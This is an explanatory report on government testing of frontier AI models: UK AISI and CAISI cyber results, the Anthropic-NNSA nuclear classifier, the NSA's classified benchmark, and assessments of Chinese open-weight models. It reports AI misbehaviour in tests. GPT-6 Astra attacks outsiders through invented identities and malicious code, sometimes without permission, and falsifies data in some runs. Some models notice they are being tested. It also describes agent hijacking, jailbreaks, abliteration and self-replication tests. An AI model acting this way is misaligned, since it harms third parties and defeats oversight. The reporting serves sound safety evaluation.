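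A month after the announcement, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The Decoder noted that no model had previously completed Cooling Tower. The April finding that Mythos Preview could not complete it was therefore out of date by mid-May, although the product still had the same name.

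The newer checkpoint may well have been more capable, but these counts are weak evidence of it. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and had three successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would have all three about one time in ten. The newer checkpoint also did better on The Last Ones, but the gain was small enough to be partly luck.

A report should say that a model "did not succeed in ten attempts with 100 million tokens" and describe where it got stuck. To write "could not", testers need many more failures, good elicitation and some reason to think that the model lacked an ability rather than a working tool. Developers have an interest in the stronger wording. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system is safe because it has no offensive cyber abilities. The strength of such an argument depends on the failed attempts behind it.

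The same caution applies when testers look for bad behaviour and rarely see it. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in such a short test were not substantial evidence either way.

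### GPT-6 Astra and the newest test

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the most recent government test of a frontier model. AISI gave those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol a new cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The range's builders had modelled the likely threats, reviewed the security of the design and not deliberately left a way in, but both Astra models found a way in and solved the range.

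This is stronger evidence than a success on The Last Ones, because Zero Energy is more like a network that somebody has tried to secure. AISI had turned off the cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer should not expect the same help from the model.

The result for GPT-6 Astra came three months after OpenAI released the model on 3 September, probably partly because AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident, while OpenAI was preparing the launch. At the time, AISI published results from a different kind of test, in which other AI models simulated the whole internet and no action could reach a real system.

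AISI's testers wanted to see whether Astra would attack outsiders to solve a difficult hacking exercise. They gave it one in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), for example by inventing identities and offering malicious code to a simulated public software project. When the testers made the instructions rule out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent).

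A clear sentence in the instructions therefore removed most of the behaviour in the simulation, but 10,000 such exercises at the lower rate would still produce about 40 cases. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead (27 per cent) when it had received only automated replies.

The main doubt is whether Astra would do the same in a real environment. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it rightly believed it was in a simulation. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. Hiding a test from a model is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

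AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September 2026, adding that Astra had attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's summary of AISI's findings had not included that comparison, and its overview called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this partly on a simulation of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks, in which its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

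Both results can be right, since Astra may behave better in everyday work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. But someone who read only the system card would have formed a more favorable view of the model, which is a good reason for an institute to publish its own report as well.

### What AISI has measured across models

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of the institute's tests. Some of the institute's later results, particularly in cyber, have already overtaken those in the report.

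Models' success rate on AISI's expert cyber challenges rose from zero before April 2025 to 73 per cent a year later. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. It described the task set as narrow, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of hacking.

**Biology and chemistry.** On 26 October 2026 AISI published tests of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will give less protection. In a similar test by SecureBio, Astra's unrestricted version reached 83 per cent of the published tools' performance, against 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48 per cent, while the 80th percentile of 12 specialists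 with doctorates was 36 per cent. These figures come from outside government, and because they cover biology, they are a poor guide to progress in chemistry.

**Autonomy.** AISI tests models on the skills they would need to copy themselves elsewhere (self-replication). Their success rate rose from 5 to 60 per cent over the period the Trends Report covers. These are controlled exercises, and a model that passes them might still fail to spread in the real world. AISI's evaluations also suggested that the length of task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold, which would leave testers and monitors with less reasoning to read.

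AISI reported a 40-fold rise in the effort needed for a jailbreak, but it still found flaws in the safeguards of every system it tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The extra effort mainly stops attackers who give up early, because a well-funded group can spend 40 times as long or use an automated attack.

### What reaches the public

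System cards are often where the public can first learn that a government tested a model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's tests on its cyber ranges, while OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on AISI's findings.

The summary of Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 names METR as an outside tester but no government institute. This fits with *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which reports that AISI was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. The public record is less clear for Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's card, has a separate heading for METR's assessment.

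When a card doesn't mention a government test, readers can't tell whether the institute had no access or the developer left the results out. Developers could remove the doubt by adding one line that lists every government body that had access to the model and the dates of its access.

CAISI's results are even harder to find. When NIST announced in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, it did not say how many it had published. The figure counts evaluations rather than models, and it includes tests after release. AISI lists three joint reports with the American institute: the two from 2024 and a preliminary assessment in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI has published other assessments of Chinese models, but for American models the 2024 reports still seem to be the main public record of its findings.

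The centre may have good reasons for some of this silence. It works with a task force of national security specialists from across the government, and it could hardly publish their findings on weapons in full.

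## Testing that needs classified knowledge: nuclear, cyber and intelligence agencies

A developer that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which answers would help. Governments classify much of that knowledge, so the developer's staff often cannot tell a useful answer from a plausible mistake. Officials who can tell may not explain why, and even a yes or no can reveal classified information. If a company could submit a hundred slightly different answers and learn which ones worried the officials, it could work out some of what they were protecting. Cyber attacks raise a similar problem, because intelligence agencies know of software flaws and techniques that they keep secret.

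### Ways to test without sharing the secrets

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the company's staff get security clearances | They can discuss the details with officials | They cannot pass the details on to uncleared colleagues who build the safeguards |
| Officials run the model inside a government network | They can put classified facts in their questions | The network needs suitable chips, and its copy of the model may be out of date |
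| Officials test the model and give only a verdict | Almost nothing secret leaves the government | The developer may not know what to fix |
| Officials and the company build a filter together | The company gets a safeguard it can use | The filter covers only what officials can describe at a lower classification |

Running the model inside a government network allows the most thorough test, but it's hard to arrange quickly. In May 2026 a shortage of Nvidia's newest chips was making it harder for the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. These networks run in data centres that are physically separate from commercial ones, and companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary centre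 for secret work. The White House had approved a $9 billion request for chips, but Congress still had to agree and construction would take time. Officials could have used an unclassified network in the meantime, but that risked exposing the secrets in their questions.

### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

The best-documented attempt to solve this problem is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the agency's specialists began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive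 nuke info* (2024). Both models were already public, so this was not pre-deployment testing. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

After a year of these tests, the two sides began building a filter. Anthropic describes a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. They developed it in five steps:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
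2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test conversations, some harmful and some harmless.
4. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the right labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

Using artificial conversations meant that the NNSA did not have to hand over classified material and Anthropic did not have to show the government its customers' conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. When Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, it was already running on a share of Claude's real traffic.

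### How good the classifier is

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it passed the remaining 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations as benign. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right.

All the errors were missed harmful conversations, so the harmful share of the test set must have been about 73 per cent (the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent divided by the miss rate of 5.2 per cent). A set of exactly 300 would have contained about 219 harmful conversations, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 harmless ones. The classifier raised no false alarms on those 81, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

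That matters because harmful conversations are much rarer in real use. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

Anthropic found that the classifier raised false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and a careful weapons engineer would probably split the work into innocent-looking questions.

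Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise security theatre because a model is only as good as its training data. She argues that if Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is moot. This is a good argument against the idea that the classifier stops secrets from leaking. But a model could also help by organising published physics, checking calculations or finding mistakes in a design, none of which requires classified training data. The results of the 2024 tests might show whether Claude gave any real help of this kind, but they remain secret. Outsiders know roughly how well the classifier recognises dangerous conversations, but not how dangerous those conversations would have been without it.

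### TRAINS and other partnerships

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. Doing so would be voluntary, and the filter would offer little protection for an open-weight model.

Less is publicly known about other developers' work with security officials, and what is known mostly concerns early access. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and that Google gave the government early access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. Neither company is known to have built a safeguard with officials the way Anthropic did.

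To make such cooperation routine, the American institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. The institute, now called CAISI, still chairs the taskforce. The founding members were the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Homeland Security (including CISA) and Energy (including ten national laboratories). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members work together on developing tests and attacking models, in fields from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

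With TRAINS, a developer can deal with one institute instead of negotiating with every agency that has relevant secrets. NIST (2026) explained in slides from March that CAISI shares results confidentially with developers so that they can improve their safeguards, and that TRAINS passes findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions. A company that submits a model for a safety test may therefore also be showing those agencies what the model could do for them. The same slides list cyber, chemical and biological abilities under CAISI's national security evaluations but not nuclear ones, which suggests that the Energy Department still leads on those.

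In Britain, AISI runs the tests and draws on other agencies' expertise. When Peter Kyle renamed it in February 2025, his department listed the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, as a partner in assessing frontier AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped AISI secure its test environment after the July 2026 incident. The government has published little about how these bodies divide the classified work. But AISI remains the most publicly visible British testing body and has published detailed scores from its cyber tests, whereas the American government has moved its main cyber assessment into an intelligence agency.

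### The classified benchmark

For cyber attacks, Executive Order 14409 sets up something close to the verdict-only arrangement. Under section 3(a), in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have to:

- develop and maintain a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models;
- determine the threshold at which a model should be designated a covered frontier model;
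- share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists both take this to mean that the director decides which models cross the threshold as well as setting it, though a narrower reading might give the director only the choice of threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order gives the final determination to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order requires consultation with NIST on building the process, but does not list NIST among those the director consults on the determination.

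The designation determines which models a participating developer offers for the voluntary review of up to 30 days. It depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not be designated.

### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA is an obvious choice for judging AI models' hacking ability. It breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so its staff know what a realistic attack looks like. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and the people to attack top models in tests. That is unfair to CAISI, which has completed dozens of evaluations, but CAISI has only a few dozen staff, far fewer than the NSA.

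The NSA also wants the models for its own use. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that it wanted "access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. According to Defense One, the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A recently departed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that ending the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

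This gives the NSA a conflict of interest. An agency that can use a model to break into foreign networks has a reason to delay others' access to it, or to keep secret a flaw that the model finds. No public evidence shows that this has affected a designation, but the whole process is classified, so such evidence would probably not be public.

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or explain the objections, so it is hard to judge whether the government had good reasons. If he is right, the review works more like a licence than the order suggests, since section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing under that section.

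Sometimes the developers have the dangerous knowledge before the government does. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused. A fixed benchmark would be of little use in such a case, because officials can't write a test for a discovery they don't expect, so they depended on the companies to report their progress.

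### One official with two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. If the benchmark contains a broken task or allows too few attempts, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and the director who approved the test would have to notice the error.

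The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable.

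This would help catch technical errors, but it would do less to guard against the influence of the NSA's own interests. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. But a centre that relies on Defense Department contracts may hesitate to contradict the NSA, which is part of that department. It would be safer if the assessors also reported to Congress's intelligence committees.

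The order's supporters have a reasonable case for secrecy. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says that an "early look" at powerful models helps the government learn more about the security risks. The most realistic tests might use unfixed flaws or methods that American spies still rely on, and publishing such tests would help attackers. Published questions could also end up in the next model's training data.

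These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the whole process. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and suggests copying export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that triggered those controls, but kept its assessment methods secret. An equivalent for AI might list the kinds of automated attack that trigger a review, or use training computation as a first screen. De Mooy notes that computation alone would be a poor guide, because better algorithms and further training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the threshold. Publishing the criteria would at least let developers find out in advance whether to expect a review.

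### What a classified result tells outsiders

A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but the order gives it no right to see the model's scores or the reasons for the decision. Officials share assessments "as appropriate", and Senator Budd's office (2026) reads the order as leaving that decision to the NSA's director. A company told only that its model is covered learns that the model is good at hacking, which it probably already knew, but not which attacks worried the testers or whether a particular safeguard would stop them. De Mooy wants developers to get a written explanation, with narrow redactions, and a right of appeal to another authority. Officials could also follow the NNSA's example and write a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's engineers are allowed to read, which would improve the safeguards more than an appeal would.

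The public learns far less. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the White House finished the tests in August 2026, an official did not immediately say what metrics they used or how the government would report the results.

A model may lack a public designation because it scored below the threshold, because its developer declined the review, or because the government designated it without saying so. Open-weight models are outside the programme. A designation means that the government considers the model unusually capable of cyber attacks, and a completed review does not show that anyone fixed the problems found. De Mooy expects companies to want to say that their models completed the security review, and customers could easily mistake this for a certificate of safety.

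Agencies can give useful warnings without revealing the evidence behind them. After the companies reported their progress on encryption, the NSA issued a public warning and specific guidelines for businesses. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) also joined CAISI and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for AI-related incidents. Senator Budd, who praised the NSA's expertise, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

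De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, plus prompt notice when a review leads to a restriction. With so few frontier developers, readers could sometimes guess which model a figure referred to. That seems a minor drawback, since knowing that a review took 25 days would not help anyone attack a network.

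## Testing Chinese and other foreign models

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. After the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers who have the weights can control which version they test and keep their questions secret, which American developers rarely let them do.

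Tests of foreign models usually come too late to affect their release. CAISI finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model 22 days after the company published the weights, and released the results nine days later (CAISI, 2026). By then Z.ai could not recall the model, and users could remove its safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results only as evidence of how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. The findings are mainly useful to defenders, who learn what attackers can now run, and to organisations choosing a model.

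Developers sometimes offer a model as a service before they publish its weights, which leaves a short time for testing. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company used this interval to cut hacking data from its next model before publishing the weights.

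### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

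DeepSeek's models did worse on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

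CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar work, although DeepSeek's list prices were lower. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* attributes the difference to the retries and extra steps DeepSeek's model needed.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates were fairly low. In one set of questions, V3.1 followed the party's line in 12 per cent of its Chinese answers and 5 per cent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American ones.

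Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable model yet from a Chinese developer, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, which was the same as V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5 per cent. On questions from a Stanford mathematics contest, it scored 93.1 per cent and narrowly beat GPT-5. It agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. These censorship figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones, because CAISI had expanded its question set since September.

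### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its evaluation on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and found that the model lagged behind the American frontier by about eight months. Five of the benchmarks show how uneven the gap was:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
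| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI estimated the hacking score of DeepSeek's V4 Pro from only some of the tasks. V4 Pro cost less than its closest American competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. So CAISI's claim from seven months earlier, that DeepSeek's models cost more, was no longer true.

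### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's next report, on GLM-5.2, was more favourable. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI tried publicly available hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. But the model's safeguards depended heavily on how someone phrased a request. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build working attacks.

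UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The main one was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent, GLM-5.2 24 per cent, and the leading American models 76.2 per cent on average. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that the institutes did not name the American models.

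The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over, in April. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. If that were its true success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

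### How to calculate a lag in months

To say that a model is eight months behind, an evaluator first has to put many models on one scale. CAISI borrows a method from school exams, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

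A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI expresses ability in points, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

The lag for V4 Pro then takes three steps:

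1. Run the models on the same tasks and calculate their scores. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave each of its five domains equal weight.
2. Find when an American model first reached V4 Pro's score. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.
3. Subtract that date from V4 Pro's release in April 2026, which gives eight months.

By the same calculation, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was six months behind overall (GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025) but only four months behind on cyber tasks (Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026).

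V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, which makes little difference here. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the top American score rose by roughly 33 points a month between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points is less than a month of progress.

Release dates can have a larger effect on the estimated lag between American and Chinese models. Companies release frontier models only every few months, so a few extra points may match a Chinese model with a later American one and shorten the lag by months. CAISI reduces this problem by also fitting a trend line through each country's best models. The lag also depends on which date is used when a company launches a service before publishing the weights. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges. The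 lag is four months if measured to the launch in October, and five if measured to the release of the weights in November. The later date is more relevant to defenders, because from then on Moonshot could no longer control who used the model.

### Why the answers differ

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. It tests only hacking, and it groups models by whether they are open or closed, not by country. The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a test network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

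Several evaluators have estimated how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro is behind closed models, and the results depend on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches it with a closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. DeepSeek gave its own estimate in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

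| Measure | Closest match for V4 Pro | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek's own paper | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |

AISI's headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, which was further behind on the simulated network.

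V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests but was well behind it on hacking and on PortBench. The mathematics scores are so close to 100 per cent that a better model could score only slightly higher. PortBench is private, so its tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data. Estimates of the lag are therefore more believable when they are based on private tasks, but the weight given to each test is still a matter of choice. For example, a bank worried about hackers has no reason to let school mathematics count for a fifth of the total.

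GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower when CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai recommended. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated the models. When it allowed 20 times as many tokens per attempt and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. Small differences between reports deserve little attention, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's test and 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later.

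Both institutes turned off the American developers' outer filters to measure what the models could do. Ordinary customers get less help because the filters stay on, so for an attacker choosing between a filtered American model and an unrestricted Chinese one, the difference is smaller than the gap in scores. The gap is larger if the comparison includes models that only selected partners can use. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, and 57 for the restricted Mythos Preview.

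Evaluators outside government disagree in similar ways. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put open models six to seven months behind on cyber in October 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap has averaged four months since January. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", citing a leaderboard on which users vote for the answer they prefer. In March, Anthropic led Alibaba on that leaderboard by 54 points, which means users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time. Such votes help to compare chatbots as products, but they are very weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network.

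For hacking, a lag of roughly four to seven months seems the best supported, because AISI and Epoch AI separately reached similar figures and K3.1 Pro also fits that range. But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a later version of Z.ai's model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt to hack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

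### Whether the reports serve trade policy

The Commerce Department gave people good reason to suspect that the testing had a political purpose. When it released the 2025 results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Even a defence of CAISI's research can sound like trade policy. In June 2026, after reports that the White House had stopped the centre from publishing, Senator Budd's office argued that the centre's work helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

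Eric Hartford, who builds models without the usual restrictions, called the 2025 evaluation a "hit piece" and complained in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. Of the four American models CAISI tested, only gpt-oss was open, so the large difference in jailbreaking may partly reflect the difference between open and closed models rather than between countries. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards have the same problem, because the American models had their developers' filters on and GLM-5.2 had none added. The tests fairly compare what a customer would get, but not how carefully each company trained its model.

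A similar objection applies to the cost comparison. CAISI used the best American model to show that DeepSeek performed worse, and the smaller GPT-5-mini to show that DeepSeek cost more. Both findings can be true, but a customer can't necessarily get both advantages from one American model.

Hartford also points out that a downloaded model, unlike DeepSeek's own app, sends no data to China, and that CAISI found no backdoor. These points are a good answer to fears of spying, but they don't address the findings on hijacking and censorship, since those weaknesses are in the downloaded weights.

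His objection to private benchmarks is harder to settle. CAISI has good reason to keep some tasks secret, but this prevents outsiders from checking the results that matter most. For example, CAISI relied on PortBench, a private benchmark, when it disputed Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI could let AISI run the private tests and publish its own scores, which would keep the questions secret and give foreign readers a second opinion.

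Outsiders can check much of the rest. CAISI publishes its formula, token budgets and model settings, and it runs many of its tests on AISI's free Inspect software. CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are public, and anyone with enough computing power can test the same Chinese weights on them. CAISI also reproduced some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set up their models correctly, and said it had committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results.

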